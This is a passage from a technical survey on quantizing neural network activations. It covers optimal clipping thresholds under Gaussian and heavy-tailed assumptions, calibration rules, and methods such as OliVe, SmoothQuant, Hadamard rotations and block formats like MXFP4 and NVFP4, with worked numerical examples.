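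The numbers support a narrower conclusion. The new design made the outlier four times smaller, but a ratio of 7 is far below the usual threshold of 1,000 for a massive activation. In the standard model, the leading channel was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, which is typical of an outlier channel. Normalizing the queries and keys also gave a small outlier, but without the concentration on the first token, and it did not clearly hurt performance. Ledger Residuals still adds values along fixed channels, so its results do not contradict those of Ji and colleagues, who removed that addition.

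Most of the proposed causes are compatible because they explain different parts of the far tail. Softmax-1 removed attention sinks but left outlier channels, whereas changing the optimizer brought kurtosis close to 3. This suggests that the optimizer is the main reason large values concentrate in particular channels. Attention better explains why the most extreme values occur on certain tokens, such as the first, and the MLP weights explain how a model can produce these values in a single layer. Residual connections then carry them through the later layers.

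The measurements do not fully separate these roles. A model's first token could have low kurtosis because its vector is no longer unusually large, or because the optimizer has spread the same large vector over many channels. Measuring the vector's length would distinguish the two cases, since spreading it this way is a rotation, which changes kurtosis but not length.

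## Where to clip: thresholds under Gaussian and heavy-tailed assumptions

An engineer can clip a finished model's extreme activations to the range from −α to α, where α is the threshold. If the engineer knows how the activations are distributed, a short calculation gives the threshold that minimizes the mean squared error.

### Rounding error and clipping error

Banner, Nahshan and Soudry (2018), in *Post training 4-bit quantization of convolutional networks for rapid-deployment*, split the error into two parts. With b bits, they divide the range from −α to α into 2^b equal intervals and round each value to the middle of its interval. The step is therefore 2α/2^b. (The grid described earlier for absmax scaling has one point fewer and includes zero.) If values are equally likely to fall anywhere within an interval, the average squared rounding error is the step squared divided by 12, which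 gives

rounding error = α²/(3 × 4^b).

Clipping changes a value x beyond the threshold by x − α. For a distribution that is symmetric around zero with density f, the average squared change is

clipping error = 2 × ∫ (x − α)² f(x) dx, with x running from α to infinity.

As α rises, the rounding error grows and the clipping error shrinks. The total error is smallest where a small increase in α raises the rounding error by as much as it lowers the clipping error. *Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training* (2022) plots the measured error against the threshold for layers of the image network ResNet-50. The curves have this minimum, and its position depends on both the distribution and the number of bits.

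For a Gaussian, let t = α/σ, let φ(t) be the standard Gaussian density and let Q(t) be the share of values above t. The integral works out to

clipping error = 2σ² × [(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)],

and the total error is smallest when

φ(t) − tQ(t) = t/(6 × 4^b).

This equation has no closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically. At 4 bits, both sides are about 0.0017 when t is 2.56. In the original derivation, the Gaussian formula in Banner and colleagues' appendix has a stray factor of α. *StatQAT* (Aktukmak, Huang and Ding, 2026) gives the correct formula for the clipping error.

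The Laplace distribution has a scale parameter, written β here, which equals the average distance from the mean. Its σ is √2 × β. The clipping error is 2β²e^(−α/β), so the best threshold satisfies

(α/β) × e^(α/β) = 3 × 4^b.

Banner and colleagues give the solutions as 2.83β, 3.89β and 5.03β for 2, 3 and 4 bits. Dividing by √2 converts them to σ.

| Bits | Best threshold, Gaussian | Share clipped | Best threshold, Laplace | Share clipped |
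|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71σ | 8.7% | 2.00σ | 5.9% |
| 3 | 2.15σ | 3.2% | 2.75σ | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.56σ | 1.0% | 3.56σ | 0.65% |
| 8 | 3.92σ | 0.009% | 7.00σ | 0.005% |

The best threshold moves outward with more bits because, at a given threshold, each extra bit halves the step, which divides the rounding error by four but leaves the clipping error unchanged. Clipping then accounts for most of the error, so widening the range reduces the total error even though it makes the steps larger. The Gaussian threshold moves slowly because so few Gaussian values lie further out.

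These thresholds are slightly too low at very few bits because the formula treats clipped values as if they were stored at α, although the nearest grid point is half a step lower. An exact calculation for the Gaussian gives about 2.0σ, 2.3σ and 2.7σ at 2, 3 and 4 bits.

At 8 bits, clipping Gaussian activations barely improves on absmax scaling, because the best threshold, 3.92σ, is above the typical maximum of 4,096 Gaussian values, 3.8σ. At 4 bits, lowering the threshold from 3.8σ to 2.56σ cuts the average squared error by about 44%.

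A ReLU also changes the best threshold. Its outputs are never negative, so the grid only has to cover the range from 0 to α, and b bits give the same step size as b + 1 bits on a two-sided grid. If the pre-activations follow a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, the best 4-bit threshold rises from 3.56σ without the ReLU to 4.39σ with it.

### The cost of assuming the wrong tail

Suppose an engineer measures σ correctly and uses the Gaussian threshold at 4 bits, but the activations follow a Laplace distribution. The rounding error is 0.0085σ² and the clipping error is 0.0268σ², for a total of 0.0353σ². At the Laplace threshold, these errors are 0.0165σ² and 0.0065σ², for a total of 0.0230σ². The wrong assumption increases the total error by 53%. The table shows the error from this mistake and from the opposite mistake, each as a multiple of the lowest achievable error.

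| Bits | Gaussian threshold, Laplace data | Laplace threshold, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 13 | 2.9 |

At 2 bits, the choice of distribution hardly matters. Up to 4 bits, assuming a tail that is too light is about as bad as assuming one that is too heavy, but at 8 bits it is much worse.

Heavier tails move the 8-bit threshold much further out. It is about 35σ for a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which Dotzel and colleagues fitted to the activations of Llama-2-7B. These three distributions give thresholds of 4σ, 7σ and 35σ, even though their histograms look similar near the centre.

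The share of values to clip varies less. At 8 bits it is 0.009% for the Gaussian, 0.005% for the Laplace and 0.001% for the Student-t. A rule like "clip the largest 0.01%" therefore depends less on the shape of the tail than one like "clip at 4σ".

### Choosing a threshold from data

In practice, engineers calibrate the threshold by running the model on a small sample of inputs and recording the activations. The simplest rule, used in absmax scaling, sets the threshold to the largest absolute value. A percentile rule clips a fixed share of the values. Error-minimizing rules select the threshold with the smallest squared error from many candidates. Entropy calibration instead minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much quantization changes the distribution.

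Banner and colleagues' method, ACIQ, calculates the threshold instead of searching for it. It estimates β from the values' average distance to their mean, then multiplies β by the constant for the chosen number of bits. *Improving Neural Network Quantization without Retraining using Outlier Channel Splitting* (2019) says that ACIQ first checks whether the values look more Gaussian or more Laplacian. The calculation is fast enough to repeat for every batch of inputs.

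*Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) compares several rules at 8 bits on 19 networks, without retraining any of them. The table covers four of these networks, giving accuracy for the three image networks and, for BERT-Large, how well its answers to questions overlap with the correct ones.

| Rule | ResNet-50 | Inception v4 | EfficientNet-b0 | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
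| Full precision | 76.2 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 91.0 |
| Largest value | 75.8 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 85.9 |
| Entropy | 76.1 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 37.4 |
| Clip 0.1% | 75.7 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 26.2 |
| Clip 0.01% | 76.0 | 79.6 | 68.3 | 89.6 |
| Clip 0.001% | 76.0 | 79.1 | 51.9 | 90.2 |

No clipping rule works best for every network. ResNet-50 works well with all of them. Inception v4 fails completely when the threshold is the largest value, but clipping one value in 10,000 loses almost no accuracy. BERT-Large also does better with a little clipping than with none, but clipping one value in 1,000 ruins its results. Entropy calibration works well for all three image networks but is nearly as bad for BERT-Large as clipping one value in 1,000.

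Clipping helps image networks more consistently at 4 bits because the grid is so coarse. Banner and colleagues stored activations in 4 bits and weights in 8, without retraining. ACIQ raised the accuracy of all six networks they tested, by an average of 3.2 percentage points over using each channel's full range. ResNet-101 improved from 66.5% to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% at full precision.

### Rare values with large effects

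BERT-Large's collapse shows that the share of values a threshold clips is a poor way to judge it. Guo and colleagues tested this in the smaller BERT-base. They clipped all values beyond 3σ to 3σ and kept everything else at full precision, so rounding could not cause any loss. They put the share of clipped values at about 1%, although their counts of neighbouring pairs imply about half that. Accuracy fell too far for the model to be useful. Setting the same number of randomly chosen ordinary values to zero had almost no effect.

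However, zeroing an ordinary value changes it by at most 3σ, while clipping a value of 100σ changes it by 97σ. The test is strong evidence against choosing a threshold by counting clipped values, but weaker evidence against choosing one by minimizing squared error, which penalizes large changes more heavily.

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* reports an even worse failure of percentile thresholds. The model had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so guessing would score about 50%. BERT-base scored 89.66% at full precision and 54.33% with 8-bit absmax scaling. Clipping the largest 0.1% of activations lowered the score further, to 50.54%, and clipping 1%, 0.5% or 0.01% gave about the same result. Clipping 0.01% affects only about ten of the 98,304 values in one layer for a text of 128 tokens.

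Nearly identical scores at four thresholds suggest the model gave the same answer to almost every question. In that case, the experiment cannot show whether milder clipping did less damage. It also covers only one model, one task and one random seed.

BERT-Large kept most of its performance when *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* clipped the same 0.01%, likely because that study quantizes the inputs to matrix multiplications and leaves most other operations at higher precision. Bondarenko and colleagues quantized all activations in BERT-base, including the sums in the residual stream, and traced most of the performance loss to the sum after each MLP layer. The MLP's output contains strong outliers and its input does not, so a quantization range wide enough for the output is too coarse for the input.

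Bondarenko and colleagues also tried error-minimizing thresholds for these activations, but a rule based on the smallest and largest values did better on all eight language tasks. Even the best rule scored 52.3% on the question-and-sentence task, compared with 91.6% at full precision.

The hidden state of LLaMA2-7B described earlier shows how a low squared error can be misleading. Five of its roughly 40,000 values make up over 99% of the sum of squares, so a threshold that minimizes squared error must represent those five accurately. If the threshold is near the largest of them, 2,622, the 8-bit step is about 21, and all but about 100 of the values round to zero. The squared error is still low, because the lost values account for less than 1% of the sum of squares.

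Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *InfoQuant*, make the same objection to squared error in general. The error can be small because each value changes only slightly, even when many different values end up on the same few grid points and the differences between them are lost.

Clipping the massive activations to protect the small values is no better, because normalization scales every channel by an amount that depends on how large the massive activations are. In the earlier example of a token with values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two of its 4,096 channels, normalization leaves the ordinary channels at about 0.006. Clipping the two large values to 100 reduces the root mean square from 48 to 2.2, and the ordinary channels rise to 0.13, about 20 times larger.

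In an image network, a clipped value can still be useful. The VGG-16 channel that responds to masks reaches 14σ, and clipping it to 3.56σ would still leave it among the largest 1% of values, so later layers could detect that a mask is present, but the strength of the response would be lost.

Some large values in transformers are also safe to clip. BERT's MLP layers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output never falls below −0.17. If the 8-bit grid runs from −50 to 50, its step is 0.39 and every negative output rounds to zero. Clipping at 10 reduces the step to 0.079, which leaves two grid points for negative outputs. This change alone raised BERT-Large's score from 85.9 to 90.7, higher than with any of the percentile rules, so preserving the small negative values mattered more here than preserving the large positive ones.

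### Retraining after clipping

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional networks can recover from clipping, even at 4 bits, with retraining. They argue that transformers recover less easily because their outliers are far larger.

Quantization-aware training retrains the network with its activations rounded and clipped just as they will be in use. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training would stall if it used the true gradient. As Song and colleagues explain, most methods therefore compute gradients as if rounding changed nothing, but give clipped values a gradient of zero. The weights gradually adjust to the restricted range.

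Clipping also works for transformers at 8 bits. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* reports that clipping 0.1% of activations raised BERT-Large's score from 26.2 to 90.0. Bondarenko and colleagues raised BERT-base from 52.3% to 90.5% on the question-and-sentence task by training the quantization ranges together with the weights. The contrast between convolutional networks and transformers is therefore smaller than Guo and colleagues suggest, at least at 8 bits.

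A network that recovers its score after clipping and retraining may have learned to perform the task with smaller values, so the recovery does not show that the clipped values were unimportant. BERT-Large needed a complete second round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute for a model of its size but a lot for one with hundreds of billions of weights. The score also measures performance only on the task used for retraining.

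The choice of threshold still matters during retraining. Inception v4 reached 80.1% accuracy after retraining with 0.01% of its activations clipped, but only 68.4% when its range extended to the largest value. Some methods learn the threshold by gradient descent along with the weights. When the threshold started at the largest value, learning it brought Inception v4 to 73.9%, which did not fully make up for the poor starting point in the time available.

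Aktukmak and colleagues update the thresholds at every training step to reduce the squared error. In a small ResNet with 4-bit weights and activations, this gave a test loss of 0.0058, compared with 0.0063 with full-range scaling and 0.0050 at full precision. They also calculate that a 4-bit floating-point grid, whose points are denser near zero, is less sensitive to a badly placed threshold than an evenly spaced grid. For Gaussian values, however, they found that the evenly spaced grid is slightly better at its best threshold.

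### Thresholds chosen by their effect on the output

Recent methods for large models set the clipping threshold by its effect on the model's output instead of by the error in the activations. After a learned rotation has spread out the outliers, Li and colleagues multiply the largest and smallest recorded activations by two factors, which they tune to keep the output of each transformer block close to its full-precision output. The combined method keeps 97% of full-precision accuracy on average in Llama models with 4-bit weights and activations, but that figure does not show how much of the benefit comes from clipping.

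*A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) weights each error by the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the model's predictions get worse as an activation moves away from its correct value. Thresholds chosen this way performed well against hand-picked clipping percentages but were still not optimal, probably because the method uses one average curvature for all tokens. This explanation fits the fact that massive activations occur on only a few tokens.

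The weights that multiply an activation also determine how much a clipping error matters. *SPARQLe* (2026) clips activations so that more of them fit into the lower four of their eight bits. Clipping everywhere caused substantial errors, so the method clips only the less important columns and learns the clipping limits while the model's weights stay fixed. *Timestep-Aware SVDQuant-GPTQ for W4A4 Quantization of Wan2.2-I2V* (2026) searches for a separate threshold for each layer and each stage of noise removal in a video-generation model, because the activations change as the noise disappears.

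A clipping threshold can reduce error equally well in two models but restore performance in only one. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) examines two looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with 4-bit weights and activations. One solves mazes and the other Sudoku puzzles.

| | Maze model | Sudoku model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full precision | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy, range set by largest value | 0.0% | 0.0% |
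| Accuracy, range set by 99.99th percentile | 82.2% | 0.8% |
| Output error per pass, largest value | 0.293 | 0.466 |
| Output error per pass, 99.99th percentile | 0.145 | 0.270 |

Clipping reduced the output error by 51% in the maze model and 42% in the Sudoku model, but the Sudoku model still failed almost completely. Its remaining error was close to the level at which the maze model had failed, so the 42% reduction may not have been enough.

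### When a threshold in σ is safe

A fixed multiple of σ works best for convolutional networks at 2 to 4 bits. There, the Gaussian and Laplace thresholds are close together, and a clipped value can still show that a feature is present. At 8 bits the right multiple depends on a part of the tail that few studies have measured, so it is safer to set the threshold with a percentile or a direct search.

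The method also requires a meaningful σ. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, no multiple of the ordinary or the robust σ gives a threshold that both preserves the largest activations and distinguishes the small ones. The ordinary σ is about 16, so the 4-bit Gaussian threshold of 2.56σ is 41. The step is then about 5, and more than 99% of the values are too small to be distinguished from one another. The robust σ of 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.77, which suits most values but cuts the activation of 2,622 to 0.77, which is practically zero by comparison. Sun and colleagues found that setting such activations to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text.

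An engineer can check a proposed threshold by clipping the activations at full precision, as Guo and colleagues did, and measuring the model's accuracy. If accuracy collapses, quantizing with more bits at the same threshold will not restore it.

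## Storing heavy-tailed activations in few bits

Clipping an extreme activation can destroy a transformer's output, but a grid wide enough to include it has steps too coarse for the ordinary values. Several methods keep the extreme value without using it to set the step size for all the others.

For the vector of 4,095 standard Gaussian values and one value of 100, absmax scaling at 4 bits gives a step of 100/7, or about 14.3, so every Gaussian value rounds to zero. Without the value of 100, the step would be 3.8/7, or 0.54.

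### Keeping the large values apart

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over channels of an activation times a weight, so a computer can split the sum in two and compute the parts at different precisions. LLM.int8(), from 2022, keeps the outlier channels in 16 bits and stores the rest in 8. In the model with 6.7 billion weights, six of the 4,096 channels were outliers, so about 0.15% of the arithmetic used 16 bits.

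But this method is slower, because the computer has to search each new input for outlier channels and gather them from scattered places in memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that this irregular work prevents matrix-multiplication hardware from running at full speed.

OliVe avoids the search by storing large values in place. Guo and colleagues divide the activations into adjacent pairs. If neither value exceeds a threshold, each gets an ordinary 4-bit integer from −7 to 7. If one does, its neighbour, the "victim", becomes zero, and the victim's four bits hold a code that no ordinary value uses. When the hardware detects this code, it reads the other four bits as a large value, which can be 12, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 or 96 steps from zero in either direction. If both values exceed the threshold, the smaller one becomes the victim.

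In the example, a step of 1.04 lets the largest code represent 100 exactly. That step is about twice the ideal one but a fourteenth of the absmax step. OliVe searches for the threshold that gives the smallest squared error, starting from 3σ.

In 2023, OliVe stored BERT-base's weights and activations in 4 bits without retraining and lost less than one percentage point on each of eight language tasks. On one of them, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.1%. The method needs a small decoder that existing chips do not have, so Guo and colleagues estimated its speed by simulation.

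### Separate steps for groups of channels

Giving every channel its own step would deal with outlier channels but remove much of the speed advantage of low precision. With one shared step, the computer adds products of whole numbers and multiplies the total by the step once. If each channel has a different step, the computer has to rescale every product before adding. Grouping the channels is a compromise, because four groups need only four whole-number sums, each rescaled once.

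*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* tests this on BERT-base at 8 bits, again using the question-and-sentence task.

| Storage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 89.66% |
| 8 bits, one step | 54.33% |
| 8 bits, two groups of channels | 49.46% |
| 8 bits, three groups | 66.12% |
| 8 bits, four groups | 86.18% |
| 8 bits, with the most sensitive layers in 16 bits | 89.42% |

Two groups seem to do worse than one step, but both scores are close to guessing. The 49.46% for two groups and the same study's 50.54% for percentile clipping add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if the model always output one answer with two groups and the other answer with percentile clipping.

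More groups help because fewer ordinary channels share a step with the outliers. The paper is unclear about how it formed the groups. It describes distributing the largest channels across the groups, but attributes the improvement to isolating them. The jump between three and four groups may not be typical, because it was measured with only one random seed.

### Moving scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, a method from 2023, divides each activation channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. The product does not change:

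activation × weight = (activation / s) × (s × weight).

An engineer can fold the division into the normalization that precedes the layer, so it costs nothing when the model runs. A common choice for the constant is

s = √(largest activation in the channel / largest weight for the channel),

with both taken as absolute values.

Suppose one channel's activations reach 100, the others reach 4, and the largest weight for every channel is 0.1. SmoothQuant's constant is then 31.6 for the outlier channel and 6.3 for the others. Dividing the activations by these constants lowers their maximums to 3.16 and 0.63, so the ratio between them falls from 25 to 5. Multiplying the weights by the same constants makes their ranges, which were equal, differ by a factor of 5.

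On an 8-bit grid, the ordinary channels reach only 5 steps from zero before the change and 25 after it, which is enough for reasonable precision. On a 4-bit grid, they always round to zero before the change and reach one step from zero after it. The change also makes the weights harder to store. Zhang and colleagues cite a loss of up to 15 percentage points when SmoothQuant stores the weights and activations of Llama-2-70B in 4 bits.

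The method suits outlier channels better than massive activations because it uses one constant per channel for all tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, channel 1415 reaches 2,622 on the first token but has ordinary values on most others. A constant large enough to bring the first token's value into range would make the channel's other values so small that they would round to zero.

### Spreading an outlier over all channels

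A rotation multiplies the activation vector by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the vector's length. As *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) explains, quantization methods commonly use a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n for n channels. For two channels, it turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). For four channels, it turns (0, 0, −50, 0) into (−25, −25, 25, 25).

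With 4,096 channels, every entry is 1/64 or −1/64, so the value of 100 in the example shifts each coordinate up or down by 1.56. The other 4,095 values together add an approximately standard Gaussian amount to each coordinate. The largest coordinate is about 1.56 + 3.65, or 5.2, so the 4-bit step falls from 14.3 to 0.74.

The computer does not need to undo the rotation before the matrix multiplication. If X holds the activations, W the weights and R the rotation, then

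(XR)(WR)ᵀ = XRRᵀWᵀ = XWᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. An engineer can compute WR once, before using the model.

QuaRot, a 2024 method, also avoids most of the computation needed for XR. Many language models normalize a vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which a rotation does not change. QuaRot can therefore build the rotation into the weights that write to the residual stream, so the whole stream is in rotated coordinates. This does not work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on individual channels, so QuaRot has to rotate the activations there while the model runs.

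The structure of a Hadamard matrix makes this rotation fast. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports that the number of operations for n channels is proportional to n log n when n is a power of two. Rotating 4,096 channels takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for an arbitrary rotation matrix. Other widths take more work. For example, the paper builds a rotation for 14,336 channels from smaller rotations of 28 channels each.

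In *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)*, Shashank (2026) tested a random Hadamard rotation on t5-small, a 60-million-weight model that translates text. With one 8-bit scale for each tensor, the rotation improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 11 decibels in every layer, which means the squared error relative to the signal fell by a factor of about 13.

SpinQuant, also from 2024, learns the rotation instead of choosing it at random. It adjusts an orthogonal matrix to reduce the quantized model's error, keeping the matrix orthogonal throughout. Zhang and colleagues cite losses at 4 bits of about 3.5 percentage points for QuaRot and 1.9 for SpinQuant.

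### When rotated values look Gaussian

Each rotated coordinate is a sum of all the channels with different signs, so the central limit theorem can explain the Gaussian shape that Egiazarian and colleagues found after rotation.

*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a similar change in 2,048 activations from LLaMA-3-8B. Before rotation, about 1% exceeded 3 in magnitude and about 5% exceeded 1.5. After rotation, almost none exceeded 3, but 11% exceeded 1.5. The figures after rotation are compatible with a Gaussian, because a Gaussian with 11% of its values beyond 1.5 has a σ of 0.94 and 0.14% of its values beyond 3. Two thresholds and 2,048 values are too few to test the far tail.

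A Hadamard rotation does not produce a Gaussian when one channel dominates. In the example, half of the coordinates are centred on 1.56 and the other half on −1.56, so the histogram has two peaks and a kurtosis of about 2.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A random rotation whose entries vary in size would give a Gaussian with a σ of 1.85, but its largest value would be about 7.0, compared with 5.2 for the Hadamard rotation. A smaller maximum helps the quantizer, whether or not the values are Gaussian.

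Massive activations make the departure much larger. The earlier token has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two of its 4,096 channels and about 0.3 elsewhere. A Hadamard rotation moves every coordinate close to −65, −17, 17 or 65. The 4-bit step is then 9.4, so rounding preserves the two massive activations but loses the values in the other channels. At 8 bits, rotation reduces the step from 20.6 to 0.52, which is still larger than the typical value in the other channels.

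Rotation can also create an outlier. If all 4,096 channels equal 1, an ordinary Hadamard matrix adds them up in one coordinate, giving 64 after scaling, and cancels them in all the others. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels before the rotation makes such a large outlier very unlikely.

Rotation also leaves differences in vector length between tokens, which a quantizer can handle by giving each token its own scale.

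### Integer and floating-point grids

An integer grid has evenly spaced points, while a floating-point grid is denser near zero because it stores each number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. The usual 4-bit version, called E2M1, has two bits for the exponent and one for the fraction. *BATQuant* (2026) lists its positive values as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

At 4 bits, this does not preserve the ordinary values in the example. Scaling the grid so that 6 represents 100 makes its smallest positive value 8.3. Anything below 4.2 in magnitude then rounds to zero, including nearly all the Gaussian values.

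*Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) describes the two common eight-bit formats. E4M3, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, reaches 448. E5M2 has a wider range, up to 57,344, but lower precision. In E4M3, rounding changes numbers with magnitudes between 1/64 and 448 by at most about 6%, so the largest magnitude stored with this precision is 28,672 times the smallest.

That range is wide enough for some very heavy tails. In Gemma-3-27B's most extreme token, the largest magnitude was 22,300 times the median, so even there a typical value would keep its relative precision. For the vector with one value of 100, an 8-bit integer grid has a step of 0.79, whereas E4M3 represents a typical value of 1 to within 0.06.

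### Blocks with their own scale

Newer formats divide the activations into small blocks and store a scale for each, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the values in its own block. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 4-bit E2M1 numbers with an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per value. NVIDIA's NVFP4 also uses an 8-bit scale, but its blocks hold 16 numbers, which raises the average to 4.5 bits. It also stores one scale for the whole tensor.

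The scale of an MXFP4 block must be a power of two, so it can be up to twice as large as necessary. NVFP4 stores its block scales in E4M3, which allows values between the powers of two. In the running example, MXFP4 loses the 31 ordinary values in the outlier's block, and NVFP4 loses 15. Values in other blocks get a step size suited to their own block.

The OSC method (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each block its own scale and stores outliers separately. It first runs the model on three 512-token texts and records which channel in each block of 32 most often contains the largest outlier. During inference, it copies that channel to a 16-bit table, replaces it with zero, and calculates the block's scale from the remaining values. Because the chosen channels never change, the 16-bit part is a small, regular matrix multiplication.

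This works less well for the inputs to the second matrix of each MLP layer, where the extreme values move between channels. OSC stores those inputs in 8 bits instead. The table gives the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, with both weights and activations quantized.

| Storage | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 79.75 | 83.84 |
| 8 bits | 79.40 | 83.79 |
| MXFP4 | 73.66 | 81.35 |
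| MXFP4, with 8 bits at the second MLP matrix | 76.17 | 81.99 |
| OSC | 77.56 | 82.72 |
| As OSC, but finding outliers while the model runs | 77.45 | 83.02 |

Moving one kind of layer to 8 bits recovers 2.5 of the 6.1 points that MXFP4 loses on Qwen3-8B. Saving one channel per block recovers another 1.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues describe OSC as more accurate than finding outliers at run time, but in their comparison only OSC has the 8-bit layers. When both methods have them, OSC scores 0.1 points higher on one model and 0.3 lower on the other. Its main advantage would be speed, since they estimate, partly from a performance model, that it runs up to 1.78 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic with blocks of 32.

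### The crest factor

The crest factor of a group of values is its largest magnitude divided by its root mean square. It measures how much an outlier hurts absmax scaling, regardless of the size of the activations. In the running example it is 54 before rotation and 2.8 afterwards. For an integer grid that reaches Q steps from zero, the squared rounding error as a share of the signal's sum of squares is about

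crest factor² / (12 × Q²).

Doubling the crest factor therefore quadruples the error. The formula assumes the values spread over many grid points, so it fails when most values round to zero.

In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured crest factors for weights, activations and gradients from all 224 linear layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the crest factor within each tensor and repeated the measurement after a Hadamard rotation of 32 channels at a time. The last column shows the average for independent Gaussian values.

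| Values sharing a scale | Median | Upper quartile | Median after rotation | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole row | 6.2 | 11.97 | 4.15 | 3.8 to 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.48 | 2.96 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 2.39 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

After rotation, the typical block is nearly Gaussian by this measure. Even before rotation, the block medians are only 3–5% above the Gaussian values. This is good evidence about the bulk of the distribution but not the far tail, because averaging over a tensor's blocks hides a few extreme ones. The figures also do not separate activations from weights and gradients.

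The crest factor determines whether integers or floating-point numbers are more accurate. Chen, Wu and colleagues calculated that, with blocks of 32, 8-bit integers are more accurate below a crest factor of 7.55. An integer grid becomes more accurate as the maximum shrinks, whereas the relative error of an 8-bit floating-point number stays nearly constant. At 4 bits, the crossover is 2.04 for blocks of 32 and 2.39 for blocks of 16 with the more exact scales.

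They then quantized 12 language models with 0.6 to 235 billion weights and measured how far each model's predicted probabilities moved from those of its 16-bit version. They created the integer formats for this comparison by replacing the floating-point numbers in existing formats with integers.

| Format | Better without rotation | Better with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, blocks of 32 | Integers, 12 of 12 models | Integers, 12 of 12 |
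| 4 bits, blocks of 32 | Floating point, 12 of 12 | Floating point, 12 of 12 |
| 4 bits, blocks of 16 | Floating point, 12 of 12 | Integers, 12 of 12 |

The results match the predicted crossovers. For a typical Gaussian block of 16, the integer grid has a step of 0.30σ everywhere, while the floating-point grid has steps of 0.18σ near zero and 0.70σ near the maximum. Unless the block contains an outlier, the larger outer steps add more error than the smaller inner steps remove.

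### Large maxima and 8-bit error

Chen and colleagues also tested how well 8-bit integers store the large activations in their survey. In each of eight models, they examined the layer with the largest activation. They set a single scale from 128 texts and measured the error on 256 others.

With absmax scaling, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has one of the smallest maxima, reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.1 decibels, meaning its squared error was about 0.1% of the signal's sum of squares. Most models with medium or large maxima reached only 10–14 decibels, an error of 4–10%. Clipping the largest 0.1% of values instead reduced the ratio for these models to 0.2–0.4 decibels, an error of 91–95%.

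Clipping removes most of the signal because the few largest values hold over nine tenths of its sum of squares. The other values hold roughly 5–9%. Absmax scaling lost about that much, which suggests that it lost nearly all the ordinary values.

The link between the maximum and the error is not exact. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also have small maxima, but their errors were considerably larger than that of Qwen3.5-0.8B. This is expected because the error depends on the crest factor, not on the maximum alone.

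### When rotation hurts block formats

Block scales limit an outlier's effect to the few values in its block, but rotating the whole vector can reduce this benefit by spreading the outlier to every block. The table compares the methods on the running example, using a 4-bit integer grid and exact scales. The ordinary values have a variance of 1, so an error of 1 is as bad as rounding them all to zero.

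| Method | Step | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One step for all values | 14.3 | 1.00 |
| OliVe | 1.04 | 0.090 |
| Full rotation | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Large value stored separately | 0.54 | 0.025 |
| Full rotation, then blocks of 32 | 0.52 | 0.023 |
| Blocks of 32 | 0.33, but 14.3 in one block | 0.017 |
| Rotation within each block of 32 | 0.33, but 2.8 in one block | 0.015 |

A full rotation is much better than a single step alone, but adding it to blocks of 32 gives slightly worse results than the blocks alone. Rotating within each block gives slightly better results. Massive activations make the conflict between full rotation and blocks more serious. For the token with values of 2,622 and 1,547, blocks of 32 lose at most 62 ordinary values, while a full rotation loses nearly all of them.

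*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* reports this kind of harm in real models. A full random rotation raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B in MXFP4 from 7.08 to 13.09, compared with 5.47 at full precision. Perplexity also rose in the other five models tested, though only from 6.56 to 6.65 in Mistral-7B. The paper attributes the increase to the format's power-of-two scales, which represent the largest value in a block poorly, and to the rotation enlarging values that had been small. Power-of-two scales cannot be the whole explanation, because rotation also hurt block formats with 16-bit scales.

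Part of the damage came from the weights. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, removed most of it. With GPTQ, the rotated version had lower perplexity than the unrotated one in three models, higher in two and the same in one. Learning the rotation, as SpinQuant does, reduced LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity further, to 5.99.

The effect also depends on block size. *FLAMIA* (2026) rotates the queries and keys in attention layers, typically 128 channels at a time, and compares the 4-bit output with the exact one. When the keys had outlier channels, rotation raised the cosine similarity between the two outputs from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4 but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4.

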